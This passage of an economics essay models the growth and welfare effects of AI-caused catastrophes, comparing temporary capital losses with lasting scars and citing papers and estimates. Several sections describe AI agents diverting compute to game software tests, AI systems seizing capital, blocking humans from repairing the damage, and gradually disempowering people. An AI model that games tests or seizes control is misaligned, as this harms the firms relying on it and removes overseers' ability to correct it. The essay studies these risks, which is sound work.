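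Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. They call it paradoxical that a better technology spreads more slowly. They explain that damage grows along with the technology, while a short delay sacrifices little when so much of the benefit lies in the future.

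Acemoglu and Lensman's result that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly depends on the damage being permanent. In their formula, the present cost of permanent damage is the yearly damage divided by the difference between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 3.8 percent, one unit of yearly damage has a present cost of 500 units. If the trapped sectors instead escape after ten years on average, with everything else unchanged, the present cost falls to about 10 units. Full adoption then takes about 18 years for the slower-growing technology and 9 for the faster-growing one, which reverses the result. Acemoglu and Lensman find a similar reversal when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces.

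A regulator who relied on the published figures would need to know how long a sector might remain trapped with a harmful technology. The example given of irreversible adoption is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even if they harm learning. But schools might find a way to limit that harm over a decade or two.

### A permanent loss for households

In *Hedging the Singularity*, an AI breakthrough destroys nothing and raises total consumption, but the typical household loses 25 percent of its own consumption and never regains its old share of the total. Its consumption then grows at the old rate of 2 percent, so the level loss is permanent. A second breakthrough would leave its consumption 44 percent below its original path.

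Households in the model buy AI shares as partial insurance, because AI dividends rise when a breakthrough comes. With a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. Chen warns in the preface that the paper's proposition that households without full insurance might rationally block AI development is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk.

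The consumption the household lost still exists elsewhere in the economy, so a government could reverse the loss through redistribution. In the paper's example, the household starts with 70 percent of all consumption, and the wasted share of a transfer rises with the tax rate. A tax of about 20 percent on AI owners' consumption would then restore the household's earlier consumption, even though a tenth of the revenue is wasted. If a catastrophe had lowered productivity instead, there would be no such gain to redistribute.

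If the household regained its share after a few years, it would lose much less from the breakthrough. The effect on share prices is harder to predict. The model uses a risk aversion of 4, which also sets the intertemporal elasticity of substitution at 0.25. Gourio calculated that an expected recovery can make share prices fall further when that elasticity is low.

### Pinter's common loss

The setbacks defined at the start have their closest counterpart in Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Firms in this model hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a software test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The more capacity the agents divert in total (X), the higher the probability of a loss that hits every firm:

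q = 1 − e^(−ξ·X)

Here ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If the loss occurs, part of the economy's output disappears after production, and workers and owners keep the same fraction of their income. Pinter does not specify the cause, but mentions unauthorised actions that affect other firms' systems and disruptions that spread through shared systems.

Two forces determine how much the agents divert. As they divert more, firms have fewer useful AI services and hire less labour, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Because profits are part of the agents' objective, this discourages further diversion. However, a higher probability of loss encourages diversion, because it lowers expected profits without lowering the agents' scores.

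If the second force is strong enough, the same economy can have several possible outcomes. In Pinter's illustration, where a loss would destroy 99 percent of output, the agents might divert 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The corresponding chances of a loss are about 14, 83 and 99 percent.

Investors also install too much AI capacity in the one-sector version, because each ignores the risk their capacity adds for everyone else. In an example where a loss destroys half of output, a planner would install 14 percent less. This version ends with the period in which the loss may happen, so it has no later years in which output could recover.

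Pinter adds those later periods in an extension. AI capacity lasts for one period, and households save about 35 percent of income to build the next period's stock. At first the agents divert 10 percent of capacity and the chance of a loss is 4.88 percent. A loss at that point takes 20 percent of income, and because households still save the same fraction, they build only 80 percent as much new capacity.

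After a loss, useful AI services are scarcer and worth more. The agents divert about 7.5 percent of the smaller stock, and the chance of another loss drops to 2.97 percent. If no further loss occurs, saving gradually rebuilds the stock, and diversion and risk rise again.

In this example, people lose income. Productivity stays the same, and capacity falls only because people can't afford to replace all of it. With Pinter's parameters, output is 20 percent below its old level in the period of the loss, then 6.6, 2.1 and 0.6 percent below it in the next three periods. Without the fall in diversion, output would be 7.5 percent below its old level in the first period after the loss, rather than 6.6 percent.

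Recovery is fast partly because all AI capacity wears out every period and households replace the whole stock from current income. The length of a period is not specified, so the example does not give a recovery time in years. If AI hardware lasted five years, one period would be five years and the output gap would take about ten years to shrink from 20 to 2 percent. Pinter suggests adding gradual depreciation and adjustment costs, which would both slow rebuilding. Whether investors still install too much capacity in this dynamic economy is an open question.

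### The same loss with three kinds of recovery

The following illustrative calculation is not from Pinter. It uses the parameters of the dynamic example and changes only what happens to productivity after the loss. In each case, income falls by 20 percent in period 0 and no further loss occurs. Productivity is intact after the healing loss but stays 20 percent lower with the level scar. Pinter's economy has no trend growth, so a growth scar here means productivity starts from its old level and falls by 1 percent every period.

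| Percent below old output | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healing loss | 20 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent level loss (level scar) | 20 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Growth scar | 20 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 26 |

The level scar deepens after period 0 because lower output funds less AI capacity. The growth scar looks much like the healing loss for two periods and becomes worse than the level scar after about 23 periods. With Pinter's discount factor of 0.99 per period, the healing loss is as bad as permanently losing 0.3 percent of consumption. The level scar is as bad as permanently losing 29 percent, and the growth scar is as bad as losing 78 percent if productivity kept falling forever.

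Lasting damage also changes the risk of another loss.

| Chance of another loss, percent | Before the loss | Period 1 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing loss | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Permanent level loss (level scar) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Growth scar | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

With the level scar, the chance falls only to 4.5 percent in the first period. Useful work has become less productive while the score for the unauthorised task is unchanged, so the agents divert 11.4 percent of capacity, more than before the loss. Pinter's finding that a loss strengthens market discipline therefore depends on the loss leaving productivity intact. The risk falls later, but only because the economy can afford less AI.

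### A survey of language models

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for estimates three times each, using one model from each of the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. The questions described a British economy with 10,000 identical software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours over a year. Pinter asked how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 percent, and what fraction of income people would keep if that loss happened.

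In the models' central estimates, people would keep 80 to 90 percent of their income, and the chance of a loss is 0.5 to 2.5 percent when 10 percent of capacity is diverted. Pinter's model then gives a yearly chance of 0.1 to 1.3 percent at the level of diversion the agents would choose, with only one possible outcome for the economy in each case.

At the pessimistic ends of the models' ranges, people would keep only 25 to 60 percent of their income, and the chance of a loss with 10 percent diverted is 8 to 30 percent. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply yearly loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. Nobody assigned probabilities to these scenarios, so they don't show how likely such outcomes are.

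All of this evidence is weak. No AI-caused loss of this kind has happened, so the estimates can't be checked against a real case. The twelve answers are also not independent, because they came from four models that were probably trained on much of the same text. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings, and some of the later answers referred to earlier messages, although each was supposed to come from a fresh chat.

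The models' answers were also based on somewhat different definitions and assumptions. In some, diversion meant manipulating tests within a firm, while in others it meant actions that affect shared systems. One answer was based on the assumption that nobody would intervene during the year. Pinter defined a common loss as at least 5 percent of annual output, so no answer could put the share of income people keep above 95 percent. Estimates of 80 to 90 percent may partly reflect that limit.

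Even a reliable estimate of this kind would give the size of the loss but not its duration. The survey compared annual output with and without the event and did not cover the following year. If people keep 85 percent of a year's income, the whole economy might have stopped for eight weeks and then returned to normal, or productivity might have fallen by 15 percent for decades. Pinter did not fully specify how recovery would work, so different models may have assumed different durations.

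The models' failure to specify how long losses last matters even for the small central risks. Multiplying each model's probability by its loss gives an expected loss of 0.01 to 0.24 percent of a year's output. If the economy always recovered within the year, that would be the whole loss. But if every loss were permanent and the highest of these risks continued for fifty years, expected output at the end would be about 11 percent lower.

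### Can one dollar figure represent a scar?

Other researchers express the damage in money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives dollar estimates for loss-of-control scenarios, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes an insurance-style model in which analysts write catastrophe scenarios and underwriters estimate how likely and expensive each would be. Such figures are useful for comparing events that damage property or interrupt business for a few months, but they become ambiguous when output stays low for much longer.

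The next table shows why, using an economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 2 percent. The first loss lowers output by 10 percent, and the gap then closes by 5.3 percent a year. The second permanently lowers output by 10 percent. The third permanently lowers growth by half a percentage point. The last three columns give the present value of all future lost output at three discount rates.

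| Output lost, in units | First year | All years, 6 percent | All years, 4 percent | All years, 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healing loss | 10 | 108 | 137 | 159 |
| Permanent level loss | 10 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Growth scar | 0.25 | 278 | 1,000 | 3,333 |

A damage estimate that covers only the first year does not separate the first two losses and leaves out almost all of the third. A present value includes the scar but means little unless the discount rate is stated, because the present value of the growth scar ranges from less than three years' output to more than thirty, depending on the rate. The present value of the healing loss varies much less, so the choice of rate matters little for the events that insurers usually handle.

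The value of what an event destroys does not by itself determine how far output falls or whether it recovers. If attackers wreck 30 units' worth of machines in an economy with 300 units of capital, a property insurer would record a loss of 30. With a capital share of one third, output falls by about 3.5 percent and then recovers. In an AK economy, the same loss lowers output by 10 percent permanently. If an event damaged no machines but left firms unable to trust their software, the recorded property loss might be zero.

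Insurance models also multiply the frequency of an event by its average cost. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and the discount rate is 4 percent, the losses in the table have expected costs of 1.4, 5 and 10 units a year. An underwriter who estimated the first year's damage perfectly could still be wrong several times over about the value of preventing the event. Past claims would not help much, because business interruption insurance usually pays only until the firm has had time to reopen or a fixed term ends.

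Analysts could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for expected output at several dates instead of a single total. With the healing loss, output would be 9 percent below its old path after one year, 8 percent after five and 3 percent after 25. With the permanent level loss, it would be 10 percent below at all three dates. With the growth scar, it would be 0.5, 2.5 and 12 percent below.

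## Which description fits which AI-caused setback

An analyst forecasting output one, five or 25 years after an AI-caused catastrophe has to know what the event would damage and who could repair it. The table compares six kinds of event that humanity would survive.

| Event | What people lose | Who can restore it | What could block recovery | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of digital and physical infrastructure | Machines, data, working software | Engineers and suppliers | Lack of parts, power or trust | Bombed cities |
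| AI investment bust with a financial crisis | Credit and planned investment | Banks, investors, governments | Bad debts | Banking crises |
| Epidemic made with AI help | Lives, health, schooling | Survivors, over a generation | Fear of another outbreak | Influenza of 1918 |
| War in which AI plays a part | People, capital, institutions | Residents and foreign lenders | Renewed fighting, lack of finance | Wars since 1945 |
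| AI systems holding resources or power | Control over income and decisions | Anyone still able to take it back | The AI systems themselves | Oil states, loosely |
| Reaction that halts a useful technology | Future productivity gains | Lawmakers, insurers, buyers | Lasting distrust | Nuclear power after 1979 |

### Infrastructure, credit, disease and war

An infrastructure failure comes closest to a pure capital loss. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts the cost at £92 million, and the hospitals soon recovered.

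A failure at an AI company could spread much further. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could disrupt many firms at once. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers. This concentration makes the initial loss larger but not necessarily longer-lasting, because one repair at the supplier reaches every customer.

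An investment bust would do its damage through debt, leaving the chips and buildings intact. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) covers the largest American banks' exposure. Seven technology companies have about $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some obligations twice.

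Some of the arrangements would spread losses in a downturn. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers pledge as collateral. If chip prices fell, the makers would have to honour these guarantees just as their own sales were shrinking. Wu (2026), in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, reports that the Bank for International Settlements has warned that much of the money flows through loosely regulated private lenders.

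*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that an AI bust would spread mainly through share prices, corporate investment and data-centre loans. Household debt, which made the 2008 crisis so damaging, would be less of a concern.

Published estimates of the output lost in a bust are moderate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reports a January 2026 IMF estimate that a market correction would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In a Bank of England scenario, a sharp fall in AI shares lowers British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. But past banking crises lowered output by around 10 percent, with little recovery. Even a one in ten chance that the bust would turn into a banking crisis therefore adds an expected loss of 1 percent, more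 than twice the IMF's figure for the correction itself.

A bust could happen without the technology failing. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) points out that competition could lower AI companies' profits even if the hoped-for productivity gains arrive. Investors would then lose money, but everyone else would still benefit from cheap AI, so any scarring would come from the financial system.

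Most of the harm from an epidemic never appears in output figures. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. A deliberately caused epidemic would probably leave more lasting fear than the 1918 influenza did, because people would still know how to cause another. That fear could lower investment for decades, as in Kozlowski and colleagues' model of the 2008 crisis.

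*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines catastrophic risks as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. This definition usefully separates them from existential risks, but growth models cannot use it because it assumes the recovery they should estimate.

AI might affect how likely a war is and how quickly it escalates. Recovery would depend more on what the fighting destroyed, whether peace held, and whether firms could borrow. The Middle East war that began in February 2026 gives some idea of how an energy shock develops. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and attacks on energy infrastructure, oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of $68 over the previous decade. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records that prices fell to just above their pre-war level after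 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June.

The recovery was still incomplete in November, when the ECB described continuing supply disruptions and warned that strategic oil reserves would provide less of a cushion over time. Physical damage considerably affects such forecasts. In April, the IMF projected global growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 if the conflict stayed limited. CGTN (2026) reports that the IMF projected around 2 percent in a scenario with greater damage to energy infrastructure.

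### Lost control and halted technology

AI systems might seize capital without damaging it. If they took 30 percent of the capital stock and used it for purposes that people did not value, the effect on people would be much like losing that capital in a fire. If people could still save and build, they would replace it at the pace given by the Solow model. If the AI systems also denied people access to land, electricity and chips, the loss would be permanent. The national accounts might not show a fall in output, because the seized machines might still produce something.

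Some of the damage would come from people's efforts to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that recovery would be fairly straightforward if containing the AI did not require major restrictions on critical infrastructure. Severe restrictions could break supply chains and cause a catastrophe of their own. People could lift the restrictions once the danger had passed, but by then some suppliers might have closed for good.

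A public or legal reaction can cost more than the event itself, even though the reaction destroys nothing. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused losses of about $150 billion in today's money. Deaths accounted for $14 billion and property for $42 billion. Most of the rest came from consumers' fear. Insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which left airlines and builders unable to meet the insurance terms in their loans. Flights and large construction projects stopped, and the recovery could have been much slower without federal help.

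Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars, as insurers withdraw and firms abandon the technology in a lingering "AI malaise". The mechanism is plausible, but the estimated loss seems too large. Their figures for 2001 imply that total losses were less than three times the direct losses, whereas this scenario implies more than twenty times.

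The cost of a halt depends on how much AI would have added. The IMF estimated in January that AI adoption could raise global growth by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year over the medium term. A ten-year halt would therefore leave output 1 to 8 percent lower than it would have been without the halt. Firms could close this gap by adopting AI later, unless AI research had stopped too.

Nuclear power shows that such a halt can last. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though rising costs had already reduced orders.

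### The case for capital loss

One argument for treating an AI catastrophe as a capital loss is that chips, cables and data centres are manufactured goods, and people know how to make more of them. The argument is weaker for advanced chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply, so a disaster could destroy the means of replacing them.

Losing chip factories can be worse than losing chips. Suppose a fifth of all chips wear out each year and the stock normally grows by 3 percent. The table compares a disaster that destroys 30 percent of the chips with one that destroys none but stops 60 percent of production for three years.

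| Chips below trend, percent | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of chips destroyed | 30 | 23 | 14 | 7 |
| 60 percent of production lost for three years | 0 | 13 | 32 | 15 |

Both losses are eventually recovered, so the premise still holds, but damage to factories delays the worst of the shortage by three years. The stock of AI chips has recently grown much faster than 3 percent a year, which makes new production even more important. If rebuilding the factories took ten years instead of three, the shortage would last long enough for many firms to reorganize in response.

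The argument also assumes that knowledge would survive, because model files, source code and engineering manuals exist in many copies. Copies protect against fire and theft but not against a flaw that every copy contains. They are also of little use without people who can run the systems they describe. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, notes that automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those are the skills people would need most to restart a power grid or a payment system without AI.

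AI systems that survived could speed up rebuilding by designing replacements, repairing code and coordinating deliveries. Consider a Solow economy with a capital share of one third that has lost 30 percent of its capital. If AI raised the rate at which the economy closes the gap to its previous path from 5.3 to 10 percent a year, the half-life of the gap would fall from 13 years to 7. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, the welfare loss would fall from about 3 to 2 percent of consumption. A permanent loss of little more than 1 percent of consumption would cancel this benefit.

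AI could help this way only if it had electricity and people were willing to use it. After a blackout, hospitals and water plants would have a stronger claim to scarce power than data centres. If AI had caused the disaster, operators might also refuse to use it for repairs, and containing a rogue system might require them to shut down the computers that could help. Surviving AI is therefore most likely to speed recovery from events that have little to do with AI's reliability, such as an investment bust or a conventional war.

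### The case for scarring

The best-documented way for AI to cause scarring is by eroding skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this evidence contested. The study was observational, and an earlier randomized trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to growing dependence on AI.

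Experiments over much shorter periods suggest the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with the option of asking AI for help and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their results depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people performed better while they had access to AI, but had no advantage and sometimes did worse without it.

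None of this measures how well an economy would function without AI. Lost skills reduce output only when AI is unavailable or makes mistakes that people fail to catch. Skill loss therefore matters mainly because it would make an infrastructure failure or a shutdown cost more and last longer.

The damage is a level scar only if people do not relearn the skills they have lost. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that in principle the remedy is simply to restore the practice that AI displaced. The decline is also easy to detect in people who once performed well. The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly people relearn. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a lack of skills that lowers output by 5 percent for three years is equivalent to a permanent 0.3 percent loss of consumption. If nobody relearns the skills, the permanent loss is 5 percent.

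Retraining could be harder than this suggests, because a generation that never learned a skill would have to learn it from scratch, possibly without experienced teachers. *Brainrot* (2026) describes evidence that AI assistance also interferes with learning. Knowledge workers who used AI to take on new tasks were less able to answer technical questions about those tasks and more confident in the AI.

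*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model in which human capacity can settle at a high or a low level. If heavy AI use pushes capacity below a threshold, it keeps declining even after AI use returns to its original level, and only direct investment in skills or a temporary change in conditions can reverse the decline. The colonoscopy and puzzle results are consistent with this model, but they are equally consistent with skills that return after a few months of practice.

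Firms might not provide that practice in advance, because it reduces output while the AI is working and a worker who has kept the skill can take it to a competitor. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this choice and finds that workers' freedom to leave changes both how much practice a firm provides and which workers receive it. A society could therefore end up with too few people able to take over in an emergency, even if every firm decided sensibly for itself.

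Firms will not need every skill they lose. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described losing some of their ability to judge applicants, but some also expected to gain new skills. Firms can also replace a lost skill with a different AI provider, older software or a simpler procedure. More than 80 percent of deployments rely on three providers, so switching providers would be easy if one failed, but not if a flaw or a law affected all three.

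The case for scarring also rests on damage to institutions. A catastrophe could leave banks unable to lend, courts unable to settle claims and insurers unwilling to cover AI. After 2001 the US federal government helped to restore insurance within a few years, and the ECB reports that reforms since the 2008 crisis have left European banks with ample capital. In both cases the state still functioned, whereas after the wars that Balima and colleagues studied, productivity stayed low and many firms could not obtain finance.

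Loss of control is the hardest damage to repair, because the AI systems that caused it might stop people from repairing it. A permanent scar is therefore more plausible than after a storm or a banking crisis, but anyone who predicts one has to explain why shutting down, isolating and outcompeting those systems would all fail.

Unlike the other scars, a halt to adoption may prevent a worse loss. Suppose a pause permanently lowers output by 4 percent but might prevent a catastrophe that would destroy 30 percent of capital. In the AK model with logarithmic utility, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 11 percentage points. In the Solow economy with a capital share of one third and a discount rate of 2 percent, the loss from the catastrophe is only about 3 percent of consumption, so the pause would not be worthwhile even if it prevented a certain catastrophe,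 unless the catastrophe also killed people or left a scar.

### When output grows but people lose their claim on it

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their work. It need not begin with a single event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence, and notes that this could happen amid material prosperity. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself make disempowerment permanent, since people may still be able to take those decisions back.

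Growth models handle badly the case where AI raises output but people receive a much smaller share of it. Suppose AI raises growth to 5 percent a year for fifty years, and output rises from 100 to 1,147. If people's share of income falls from 100 to 5 percent, they end up with 57. Without AI, at 2 percent growth, they would have had 269. Output is more than four times what it would have been without AI, but people have 79 percent less. A model of capital loss or scarring that tracked only total output would show a large gain.

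One popular argument holds that output itself would shrink, because people without wages cannot buy what machines produce. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, tests this with a simple model in which workers spend 90 percent of each extra unit of income and owners of capital spend 20 percent. Output is 100, and labour receives 60 percent of it. Households also spend a baseline of 38 units that does not depend on income. Automation cuts labour's share to 5 percent and lowers prices, which raises baseline spending only to 40. Output is baseline spending divided by one minus the average share of extra income that people spend:

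before: 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

after: 40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52

Output falls by 48 percent even though the economy could produce far more. This result depends heavily on people wanting little more than they already buy. If cheaper goods doubled baseline spending to 76, output would fall only if labour's share dropped below about 6 percent. The simple model also assumes that owners' savings do not become investment. Imas considers the conditions for a decline too extreme to be likely, because people keep finding new things to buy and governments would probably respond. He adds that GDP is the wrong measure of the harm anyway.

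A falling labour share does not prove harm either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share in twelve industrialized economies is above the level that would maximize wages, so a technology that reduced it could raise pay. For example, workers receive more from 50 percent of 150 units (75) than from 60 percent of 100 (60). The estimate assumes competitive markets, so it would not apply if a few AI companies used market power to keep the gains.

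Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, proposes a more direct measure called "Ghost GDP", which is output growth minus growth in total labour income. If output grows by 5 percent and total labour income by 1 percent, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. This would reveal a problem that output figures miss, but it exaggerates the loss for people who own shares or receive pensions or public benefits, so measuring what people consume would be better.

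Measuring consumption still leaves out the loss of power. In the example above, people whose share fell only to 50 percent would have 573 units, more than twice as much as without AI, but might have no say in what happened next. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares this future to states that live on oil revenue and so depend little on their citizens' work. It states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are a better comparison than the paper's description suggests, because many of their citizens live comfortably with little political power.

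Legal ownership might not protect people either. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run and people would own, and suggests that owners might reward a successful AI by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Each owner could gain from such a bargain while people as a whole gave up a little more control.

Disempowered people, unlike the households in *Hedging the Singularity*, could no longer make a government restore their income by taxing the owners of AI. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain. They also use economic impact as a proxy for severity, which would have missed much of it anyway. Modelers can at least report people's consumption separately from total output, but they have to describe separately, in words rather than percentages, whether those people could still change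 course.

### Mixed specifications

Few of these events are purely a capital loss or purely a scar, so it makes sense to give each one a healing part, a level scar and a growth scar. The log loss in output after t years is then

D(t) = a · e^(−k·t) + b + h · min(t, T)

where a is the part that heals at rate k, b is the level scar, and h is the reduction in annual growth, which lasts for T years. By the earlier formulas for each part, the average log loss at a discount rate of r is

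M = a · r / (r + k) + b + h · (1 − e^(−r·T)) / r

and the consumption equivalent is 1 − e^(−M).

Under logarithmic utility, an uncertain growth scar reduces expected welfare in proportion to its probability. A one in 25 chance of losing half a percentage point of growth for fifty years reduces it by as much as a certain loss of 0.02 percentage points over the same period. An analyst therefore only has to estimate how likely a growth scar is, without deciding whether it will happen.

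The values in the next table are illustrations, not forecasts. They use an annual discount rate of 2 percent and an annual healing rate of 10 percent. Losses are log losses multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage losses when small. The growth scar lasts fifty years, except in the last row, where it lasts ten.

| Event | Healing part | Level scar | Growth scar, points a year | Cost, percent of consumption |
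|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | 8 | 1 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Investment bust with a financial crisis | 3 | 6 | 0.02 | 7 |
| Epidemic, per survivor | 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Major war | 15 | 15 | 0.02 | 17 |
| AI systems holding resources, people's consumption only | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Ten-year halt to adoption | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |

The level scar for the investment bust is close to the lasting loss that Jordà and colleagues found after peacetime recessions with a financial crisis. The war row is based on Nakamura and colleagues' finding that economies regained about half of what they lost in the average disaster. The growth loss from a halt is near the middle of the IMF's range for the gains from adoption. The infrastructure and epidemic rows have weaker support, and the row for AI systems holding resources has no historical basis.

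The infrastructure failure and the investment bust begin with the same total loss of 9 points, but the bust costs more than twice as much because most of its loss is permanent. If distrust of AI turned 3 points of the infrastructure failure's temporary loss into a level scar, the failure's cost would rise from 3 to 5 percent, even though output in the first year would be the same.

Adding up the rows would still understate the cost of several events at once. Bales argues that AI could cause many separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which interact to do much more damage than they would separately. In a growth model, one event can slow the recovery from another. If infrastructure failed during a financial crisis and firms could not borrow to rebuild, the healing rate might drop from 10 to 3 percent a year. The part of the infrastructure loss that heals would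 then cost 3.2 percent of consumption instead of 1.3, in addition to the cost of the financial crisis itself.
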